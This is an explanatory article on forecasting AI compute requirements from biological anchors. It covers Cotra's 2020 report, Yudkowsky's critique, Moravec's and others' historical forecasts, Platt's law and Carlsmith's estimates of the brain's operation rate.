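# The objection that biological analogies cannot anchor AI compute requirements

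## Biological compute anchors and the objection to them

A biological anchor is an amount of computation, estimated from biology, that forecasters use as a guide to how much human-level artificial intelligence will need. It may be the computation a human brain performs each second or over a childhood, or the total performed by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Forecasters can then use the trend in computing prices to estimate the year in which that much computation will be affordable. Several well-known AI forecasts are based on this reasoning.

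Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the most detailed of these forecasts, the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked all such forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that figures drawn from biology have never worked as predictors, that brains and machines use computation too differently for the comparison to mean much, and that AI researchers are held back by not knowing how to build a mind. Even so, he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did.

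### Operations, rates and totals

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with a fixed number of digits. A total number of FLOP is different from a rate in FLOP per second, though writers often abbreviate the two almost identically. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, according to Joe Carlsmith's study of the brain for Open Philanthropy. At that rate it would need about three days to perform 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

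The dispute over anchors involves many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The Fugaku supercomputer would take a month to perform 10^24 FLOP and about eight million billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP, the largest of Cotra's central figures.

It also matters whether a figure refers to training an AI model or to running it. Most current models are neural networks, large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. The total computation this takes is called the training compute. Running the finished model takes far less. In *Biological Anchors*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of medium-sized computer that can run it would have taken OpenAI tens to hundreds of years. A forecaster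 can therefore use the brain's rate of computation alone to estimate the compute needed to run an AI system, but not to train one.

### The forecast in three steps

The forecaster chooses a biological quantity, converts it into an amount of computation, and finds the year in which somebody will be able to afford that amount. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in its simplest form. He chose the working rate of the brain and estimated it at 10^13 operations per second, based on the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood best. He then used a graph of computer speeds to predict that supercomputers would reach that rate around 2010.

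Cotra's version has the same three steps but many more parts. Her target was transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She began with a brain-equivalent rate, the estimated number of operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Carlsmith had thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Cotra used 10^15 for the brain and ten times that for the model, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones.

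Her preferred route from there to a training total assumes a neural network of that size, built like those of 2020. It would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many from the record of existing models. The formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. H is the "effective horizon", or how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing better or worse. The bracket gives the number of examples for a model with P parameters, with α about 0.8 and K about 1,700. Cotra worked through a small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10^11 FLOP per second, 3 × 10^9 parameters and a horizon of one hour. The formula then gives about 60 billion hour-long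 examples and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. If a model can learn useful work by predicting the next word, each training example may need to last only seconds. If it has to acquire abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, such as learning new skills quickly, each example might last months or years. She therefore split this anchor into three versions, with typical horizons of about half a minute, nine hours and one year.

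The other anchors are simpler. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person does. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading. For the genome anchor, she kept the brain-sized rate of computation and the long horizon but assumed only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She simplified the evolution anchor by treating the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm performing 10^4 FLOP per second, with 10^21 of them alive at any time, over 10^16 seconds.

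| Anchor | Biological quantity | Cotra's central figure (2020) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalent rate | Operations per second of a human brain | 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, 10^16 for the AI model | None of its own; feeds the neural-network and genome anchors |
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 FLOP unadjusted; 10^27 after scaling up; 10^28 after a further correction | 5% |
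| Neural-network training | Brain-sized model, trained as current networks are | 10^31, 3 × 10^34 or 10^38 FLOP, for a short, medium or long horizon | 20%, 30%, 15% |
| Genome | Bytes in the human genome (7.5 × 10^8), as a parameter count | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

Cotra also lowered the probability that the lifetime anchor assigned to very low compute requirements. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP, or a few orders of magnitude more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it or at least earned a great deal on the way. The weights in the table add up to 90%. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case nobody would develop transformative AI this century.

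Later accounts give different values for some of these numbers. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second to get 10^41 FLOP. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* also cites 10^41, then derives slightly lower figures, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, from the energy that animals consume. Alexander's 2022 review also gives lower values for the neural-network anchors than Cotra's text does.

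### From computation to a year

The last step, converting the compute requirement into a date, uses no biology. Alexander illustrates it with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the training run would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve roughly every two and a half years. She also expected algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less computation, to halve the requirement every two to three years. (Forecasters often combine the two gains as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better methods.) If both halvings take two and a half years, each cuts the cost about 250-fold by 2040, leaving around $150 billion. Cotra projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, which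 comes to about $180 billion in 2040, the year it would first cover the cost.

With exponential growth at these rates, a requirement ten times larger delays the crossing by less than three years, at least until spending reaches the ceiling she set at 1% of GDP. This helps explain why people who admit their estimates could be off by several orders of magnitude still feel able to predict the decade.

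In her 2020 report, Cotra gave each anchor a wide probability distribution, combined the distributions by weight, and obtained a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median is also sometimes given as 2050 or 2053. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, rounded it to about 2050 and recalled a probability of roughly 15% by 2036. Alexander gives 2053 as the starting point for Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model. Strictly, 2052 is the year by which the necessary computation has an even chance of being affordable, as *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out. On the evolution anchor alone, that year would be about 2090.

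### The exchange

Moravec published his forecast in *Mind Children* in 1988, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the same style of argument to a much larger public. Cotra posted her draft in September 2020. Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with imagined dialogues, and in the first, set in 1988, he tells Moravec why the method will fail. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered him the same month. He argued that the anchors limit the range of reasonable dates without picking one out, as he also does in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Alexander weighed up both sides in February 2022 and returned to the subject in 2026 with several years of data on how Cotra's assumptions had fared.

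### What the objection claims

People tend to accept or reject Yudkowsky's objection whole. It contains at least six claims, some of which other critics have pressed as well.

1. The method has failed before. Forecasters have derived dates for AI from biological figures for decades, and the early dates have passed without it.
2. Matching the hardware did not bring AI. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10^13 operations per second within his deadline, and nobody knew how to turn one into a mind. This concerns what hardware can do by itself, where the first claim concerns the forecasters' record.
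3. Brains and machines use the resource differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and the brain compensates with massive parallelism; a chip performs billions of steps one after another. Equal counts of operations need not amount to equal work.
4. Knowledge is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky treats the arrival of AI as the product of three things: the computing power available, what researchers know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at a given level of knowledge. Only the first makes a steady graph. New knowledge might also bring a paradigm shift, a different way of building AI, which a forecaster cannot enter as a faster rate of algorithmic progress.
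5. The targets can be made to fit. Biology offers many quantities and many ways to convert them, so a forecaster can arrive at a plausible-looking decade without having learned anything about AI. It made Alexander nervous that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to what everyone else was already guessing.
6. The range is too wide to inform. Between the unadjusted lifetime figure and the evolution figure lie seventeen orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* adds that Cotra used single guesses for several inputs, such as might have been given ranges of their own, and doubts that an honest version would narrow anyone's uncertainty much.

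Any of these claims could be false even if another is true. Moravec estimated the speed at which a machine would have to run. Machines that fast arrived without human-level AI, which is evidence against the idea that speed is sufficient. It is much weaker evidence about training compute, which is a different quantity and, for most of Cotra's anchors, a vastly larger one. The third claim also doesn't rule out every use of an anchor. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really understood minds could build one that needs fewer operations per second than the brain uses. If he is right, the brain's figure is useless as an estimate of what AI will need, but it may still be a good upper limit.

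The accuracy of the final date also does not settle whether the biological anchors are sound, because a forecast can miss by decades through its other inputs, or get the year right even if its anchors are irrelevant. By 2026 Alexander no longer thought a median in the 2050s plausible, and he traced most of the error to algorithmic progress, an input that does not come from biology. Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30% a year, while the estimate Alexander takes from the research group Epoch AI is a threefold gain a year.

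## Earlier forecasts from brain and evolution figures

Yudkowsky calls biological forecasting a trick that never works. His leading example is Hans Moravec, who, according to Yudkowsky, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) for 2010. But Moravec published forecasts over a quarter of a century. Some gave dates for computers and others for minds, and the earliest came with conditions.

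### Moravec's dates, 1974 to 1999

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, but his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he estimated the gap by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. He concluded that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second, while the machines available to AI researchers performed 10^6.

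Moravec also charted the price of transistors, which was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a millionfold gap would take thirty years to close. He thought it could close in ten if a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings wired together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, at a cost of a few billion dollars. His article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, also from the 1970s, put human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he saw that no such programme was coming, and he allowed about twenty years for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, if it received as much effort as the weapons laboratories put into their work.

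Both dates passed without human-level AI, but nobody had paid for either programme.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised the brain figure to 10^13 operations per second. The 2010 date comes from this book, and readers disputed it in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. One commenter quoted the passage he took to be Yudkowsky's source, in which Moravec expects ten trillion operations per second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. That passage is a forecast about hardware, and Moravec gave later dates for AI. According to one description of the book, he expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. A 1988 review in Kirkus Reviews quotes his belief that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years".

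Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his dates between 1988 and 1998. A later revision can't explain the fifty-year forecast, because reviewers were already quoting it when the book came out. The 2010 date for AI looks like a misreading.

Moravec also had a reason not to expect AI from the first supercomputer that was fast enough. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when people are plentiful and cheap. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

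In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether progress followed the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one that any researcher could use. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a workstation that performs 100 million instructions per second, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year. Human performance needs a million times more power, so the researchers succeed in about year 20, when ordinary workstations reach that level. If a funder dismissed all but ten of them and spent the savings on supercomputers, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. He tied AI to computing power cheap enough for a great many people to experiment with.

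By 1998 Moravec had raised his brain figure again, to 10^14 instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach it before 2030 and machines to overtake the last human skills within about half a century. In 1999 his *Robot* gave 2040 as the date for human-level machines, while his article *Rise of the Robots* had them starting to rival human intelligence by 2050. In the preface to his 1998 book, he called his time scale "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run" and promised a corrected projection in a future book.

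Over twenty-five years, Moravec moved his date for human-level machines from the mid-1980s to the 2040s. The biology accounts for little of that change, and most of the early delay came from him changing his mind about who would pay for the computer. On his 1974 price chart, a brain figure ten times larger delays the date by five years. Going from a budget of a few billion dollars to a $10,000 computer, the price class he had in mind in *Mind Children*, delays it by more than twenty-five.

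### Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the evolution figure

According to Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil used a larger brain figure in 2001, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023, which did not happen. Yudkowsky equates the figure with two "pods", or large clusters, of Google's AI chips, but elsewhere in the same essay he puts ten pods at 10^19 operations per second, which would make Kurzweil's figure a fiftieth of one pod. Even a fiftieth of a pod is far more hardware than $1,000 buys. Kurzweil's well-known date for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet arrived.

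Kurzweil also forecast that $1,000 would buy ten billion brains' worth of computing by 2049. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why computing growth should keep following his graph for decades after machines could do research themselves. Kurzweil replied that it would keep following the graph because research would be faster.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reviewed several estimates of the brain's processing power and asked when hardware would match them and where the software would come from. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

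In 1999, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky named 2020 as the most realistic estimate for "seed AI transcendence", meaning an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He lists this forecast among the failures of biological forecasting. His essay gives no brain figure or calculation behind the forecast, although he had read *Mind Children* at twelve.

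The evolution figure has the least certain origin. Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 "somebody on the Internet" added up all the computation that brains had performed before modern humans appeared, and concluded that AGI was not coming any time soon. The total was 10^43 operations, or 10^40-something (he has forgotten the exact exponent). Yudkowsky rejected the number as absurdly large. He thought it measured the computation needed by someone who had no idea how to design a mind. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky suspects that the person meant it as something closer to an upper bound. The forecast gave no year for AGI, so it can't be judged wrong for missing a date.

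Moravec had already drawn the opposite conclusion from evolution in his exchange with Hanson. He estimated that natural selection had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, and took this as a sign that engineers could also produce it by trial and error.

| Forecaster and year | Biological quantity | What was to happen, and when | Outcome by October 2026 |
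|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 operations per second | Brain-level hardware in about 10 years, given an Apollo-scale programme | No programme, no machine |
| Moravec, late 1970s | Brain's operation rate | Brain-level supercomputer in about 20 years, given a weapons-laboratory effort | No such effort |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Correct |
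| Moravec, 1988 | The same | Human equivalence by 2028; robots with human intelligence common by 2038 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | Home computers at that speed before 2030; last human skills overtaken by about 2048 | Not yet due |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Several estimates of the brain's processing power | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | None given | Self-improving AI in 2020 | Wrong |
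| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 operations per second | $1,000 computer at that speed in 2023 | Wrong |
| Unnamed author, about 2006 | About 10^43 operations in total | AGI not soon; no year | Cannot be graded |

Supercomputers reached the forecast speed of ten trillion operations per second comfortably ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky dates the milestone to 2008, but Moravec points to a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and had passed that speed by 2004.

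This record shows much less failure than "never works" suggests. Only one forecast in the table, Yudkowsky's, gave an unconditional date for AI that has since passed. Such records are also biased against every method, because the earliest dates pass first and any date that passes before AGI exists is wrong.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky's second historical argument doesn't depend on any particular forecast having failed. The writer Charles Platt observed that people who forecast AI always put it thirty years away. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge cited the remark in a 1993 speech to NASA, and wrote in the abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive "within thirty years". Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge was joking about Platt. In the body of the speech, Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030. Cotra's median fell about thirty years after her report, and Yudkowsky takes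 this as a sign that thirty years simply sounds reasonable to forecasters, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will end up producing that figure.

A good test of Platt's law would track how forecasts change over time. If forecasters have real information about when AGI will come, their predicted date should stay roughly the same, and the wait should shrink by about a year every year. If Platt is right, the wait never shrinks and the predicted date keeps moving later. An average wait of thirty years fits either pattern.

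Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, drew Platt's line on a chart of past predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts. He found the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards he would apply to a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought a trend line fitted to the same points would differ noticeably from Platt's and would put a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead. Barnett then fitted a line by ordinary regression and conceded that the result didn't look great for the law. But regression gives great weight to extreme values, and the data included some very late dates. When he dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, the fit looked tolerable and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

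The verdict therefore depends on how one treats a few very distant dates. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, said the data are halfway decent only from 1994 onwards. He saw a median forecast of around 35 years since then, though the make-up of the sample had been changing. The data show that forecasters have long favoured a wait of a few decades, but they don't support a figure of exactly thirty. Karnofsky would have accepted the weaker complaint that the 2020 report's forecast fell within the usual range for AI forecasts.

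The softer complaint, that forecasters habitually say "a few decades", would discredit forecasts based on expert opinion or gut feeling just as much, since Barnett's chart covered AI predictions in general. The biological forecasts also don't fit the law especially well. Bostrom's was about 35 years ahead, Yudkowsky's 21, and Moravec's anywhere from 10 to 50. Karnofsky adds that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had used Cotra's report and arrived at 15 years or less.

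In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy gives a better reply to Platt, saying that the report's method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. If so, a forecaster using it in 1990 would have predicted a wait of sixty years, and one using it in 2020 a wait of thirty, contrary to Platt's law. But it is easier to make a method produce consistent dates after the fact, and Yudkowsky distrusts models that people fit to the past with hindsight. His immediate answer, though, is only that people keep trying this and it has never worked.

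### Whether Moravec did well

Karnofsky doesn't think Moravec's forecast is embarrassing. Following Yudkowsky's dialogue, he takes it as a date between 2010 and 2020, and compares it with other views from 1988. Most people then, he says, thought AI was nowhere close and they could ignore it. Moravec was forecasting decades ahead, about a technology far beyond anything that existed, with no roadmap to it. Karnofsky infers a median of somewhere between 2025 and 2040 from Yudkowsky's essay. If that turns out to be right, he argues, Moravec came close enough that we should trust his reasoning a little more.

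Suppose the common view in 1988 amounted to a date of 2100. Moravec's date of 2010 would then be closer if AGI arrives before 2055. But Karnofsky's median in 2021 for transformative AI was about 2060, and if it arrives then, Moravec will have been off by fifty years and the common view by forty. Karnofsky's praise for Moravec is therefore justified only if AI arrives sooner than Karnofsky expected, or if the common view put it later than 2100 or gave no date.

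A simple rule of always forecasting AGI thirty years ahead would have been more accurate than Moravec's forecasts, without using any data on the retina or computer speeds. In 1988 the rule would have given 2018, which is closer than his 2010 to any arrival date after 2014, and AGI had not arrived by then. The rule also beats his two forecasts from the 1970s. It would have given 2004 where he had 1984, and about 2009 where he had about 1999.

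The dates in *Mind Children* itself do better. A forecast of 2028 is closer than one of 2018 if AGI arrives after 2023. But forty years is as round a number as thirty. A guess of "fifty years" in 1988 would have given 2038, which is closer than Moravec's date if AGI arrives after 2033. One of a handful of round numbers is bound to land near the truth, so a single close date is very weak evidence that the biology helped.

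Biology gave Moravec a reason to think early AI had too little computing power, which a round number could not have done. In 1974 his count implied that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow, while McCarthy held the orthodox view that they were fast enough. Colleagues found Moravec's estimate horribly pessimistic, but he seems to have been closer to the truth. Nobody has since built human-level AI on a machine that slow, and Moravec reports that robots began driving long distances at speed only in the 1990s, when the computers available to them had become a hundred times more powerful. This evidence supports the rough claim that early AI lacked computing power. It supports the figure of 10^12 much less, because 10^10 or 10^15 would have led him to the same conclusion.

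### How much past failure counts

Yudkowsky's argument from past failure is more qualified than his title suggests. In the dialogue set in 2006, the character who proposes the evolution figure objects that Moravec made one identifiable mistake, which was to estimate what it takes to run a mind and leave out what it takes to produce one. The character says the new calculation corrects this and should be judged on its own merits. Yudkowsky grants that an argument can have a single fault and work once that is fixed, so he thinks earlier failures justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism".

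He objects that the new argument repeats the old mistake in another form, by comparing processes that use computation too differently. This may be right, but it needs its own evidence. The old failures add little if that evidence holds up, and if it doesn't, there is no longer a common cause linking them to the new forecast.

Moravec and Cotra follow the same three steps, but her targets are much larger than his. Yudkowsky defends Moravec for leaving out training because in 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and then simply ran it. But by 1998 Moravec was describing something very like modern training. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, that would work through large sets of examples so that the results could go into every robot sold. If the robot's computer runs at Moravec's brain figure of 10^14 operations per second and the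 factory machine runs for a year, the total is about 3 × 10^24 operations. Cotra's medium-horizon figure for a brain-sized network was 3 × 10^34, ten orders of magnitude more.

Critics who think Moravec's mistake was choosing the wrong quantity will say that Cotra corrected it, but those who think his mistake was assuming that someone would know how to use the hardware will say that she repeated it, even though she allowed for algorithmic progress. Too few forecasts have come due to tell which criticism is right.

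Some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted a comparison with other methods. One argued that a critic who wants to show that a method doesn't work should say which other method did better. His impression was that forecasts resembling biological anchors had held up fairly well against the alternatives. Oliver Habryka objected that pointing out a method's failure can be useful even without a full replacement. The first commenter agreed, but still thought "the trick that never works" was an overstatement without evidence about how often it had worked.

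Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character asks what Yudkowsky's own views would have implied for Moravec's forecast in 1988. Yudkowsky believes that engineers can outdo the brain's efficiency, which suggests AGI sooner than 2010 and so would have made the forecast worse. He admits that he gives this criticism some weight. As a teenager he reasoned in much the same way, and he owned a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it. He now thinks the right answer at the time was "I don't know".

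He also writes that a person who gets something wrong doesn't get to use that as an argument that nobody can do better. This rule is fair, but it means he can't use his own forecast as evidence against others, and his is the only forecast in the table that gave an unconditional date for AI and missed it.

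## Computers that reached the brain's operation rate

Forecasters cannot measure the brain's operations per second directly, so they estimate it, usually in one of two ways. Some take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, work out how much computation that job takes, and scale up to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between brain cells and decide how many operations to count for each signal.

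### Moravec's calculation from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose it because scientists understood it unusually well and because programmers had written robot vision software that did similar work. The retina's last layer contains about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell signals differences in brightness within one small patch of the image, either across the patch or over time. Moravec therefore treated the retina as performing a million edge and motion detections about ten times a second.

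A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

brain: 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

The factor of 100,000 is roughly the brain's volume divided by the retina's. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had started from the same retina figure but scaled it by neuron count, which gave 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

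Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds that Moravec's single retina figure can lead to anything from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain, depending on the scaling factor. In a later version of the calculation, quoted by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technologies, Moravec scaled by weight. He put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that, which he rounded up. Carlsmith cites another estimate of 0.4 grams for the retina, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times heavier and reduce its rate to 4 × 10^12. Scaling by the number of synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, gives 10^14 to 10^15 instead.

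The retina figure may be too low, because the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changing light and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Two research groups have trained neural networks to predict the output of individual ganglion cells. By Carlsmith's rough estimate, those networks use 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP per second for each cell, compared with the 1,000 Moravec had allowed. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because nobody had established how small such a network could be, and because predicting a cell's exact signals may take more computation than doing the retina's job.

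Divided among 100 billion neurons, Moravec's figure gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He meant the estimate for "very efficient programs that imitate the aggregate function of thousand-neuron assemblies". Programmers had such programs for detecting edges, but not for most of what the brain does, so his figure is the speed a computer would need once somebody had written the rest.

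Moravec found some support for it in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and one third or one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

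### Counting synapses and spikes

When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses. At each synapse the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. In the simplest model, a computer can represent this with one addition. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by an allowance for each spike:

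10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

The upper allowance of 100 FLOP covers details that a single addition leaves out, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith allows a similar amount for learning, which changes the strength of connections. He also estimates the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. With 10^11 neurons, a very simple model needs about 10^13 FLOP per second, and a detailed model of the neuron's electrical currents needs about 10^17. His estimates are so rough that adding these amounts together doesn't change the range.

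Earlier writers often reached higher totals because they assumed neurons fire much faster. The Foresight Institute gives upper figures of 100 billion neurons, 10,000 connections per neuron and 100 spikes per second, which multiply to 10^17. Bostrom's 1998 estimate used the same firing rate and also came to about 10^17. A brain could not sustain that average rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Replacing 100 spikes per second with Carlsmith's range lowers the estimate by two or three orders of magnitude.

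Another modelling choice pushes the figure back up. Carlsmith's count assumes that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, with or without a spike, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second even with one operation per update.

Much of the spread in estimates also comes from how closely the forecaster wants to copy the brain. Carlsmith reports estimates by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that range from 10^15 FLOP per second, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about neurons could still give estimates many orders of magnitude apart if one wants a faithful simulation and the other wants a machine that does the same tasks.

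### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith calls the count of synapses and spikes the mechanistic method, and Moravec's approach the functional method. He also applied the functional method to the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. An image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP per second at ten images a second. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guessed how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to similar work, and how much more computation a classifier would need to match a person in every respect. His guesses gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. He compared the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" and had very little confidence in his guesses.

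Carlsmith's limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A standard 8-bit FLOP erases at least eight bits, which gives a ceiling of about 10^21 FLOP per second. The ceiling is not strict, because the brain may not compute with anything like FLOP, and in theory a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits. But several experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement is probably well below the limit, since the brain's mechanisms use far more energy than the physical minimum. For example, a typical spike in the cortex dissipates more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit.

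The communication method compares the traffic between neurons with the traffic inside computers of known speed. AI Impacts used it to estimate the brain's operation rate at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and did not vet that estimate.

Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 comes mainly from the mechanistic method. He offers it as an amount that is probably enough, rather than the minimum needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks can span the river but not how few a better engineer would need.

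Counting parts can also greatly overestimate how much a system computes. A researcher who didn't know how a V100, an Nvidia graphics chip, worked might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower estimate of the brain's computation stronger than those for a higher one, though he warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

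### When the hardware arrived

TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their measured speed in solving a standard set of equations. The table shows the first listed machine to pass each level and the first single chip to do so for about $10,000 or less, the price class used in *Mind Children*.

| Operations per second | Brain estimates at about this level | First supercomputer | First chip at about $10,000 or less |
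|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988; low end of Carlsmith's range | Earth Simulator, Japan, 2002 | Nvidia Titan X, 2016 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | Blue Gene/L, United States, 2005 | Nvidia V100, 2017 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | Roadrunner, United States, 2008 | None by 2022, when Nvidia's H100 passed it at roughly $30,000 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2001 (2 × 10^16); Cotra's allowance for an AI model | K computer, Japan, 2011 | None |
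| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range; Bostrom, 1998 | Summit, United States, 2018 | None |

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says computers first reached Moravec's figure of 10^13 operations per second in 2008. The first to do so on the TOP500 list was the Earth Simulator, in June 2002, at about 3.6 × 10^13. That agrees with Moravec's recollection that several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations per second by the early 2000s. The 2008 milestone was 10^15, a hundred times Moravec's figure, reached by Roadrunner. The earlier date slightly helps Yudkowsky's argument, because hardware this fast existed for longer than he thought without producing a mind.

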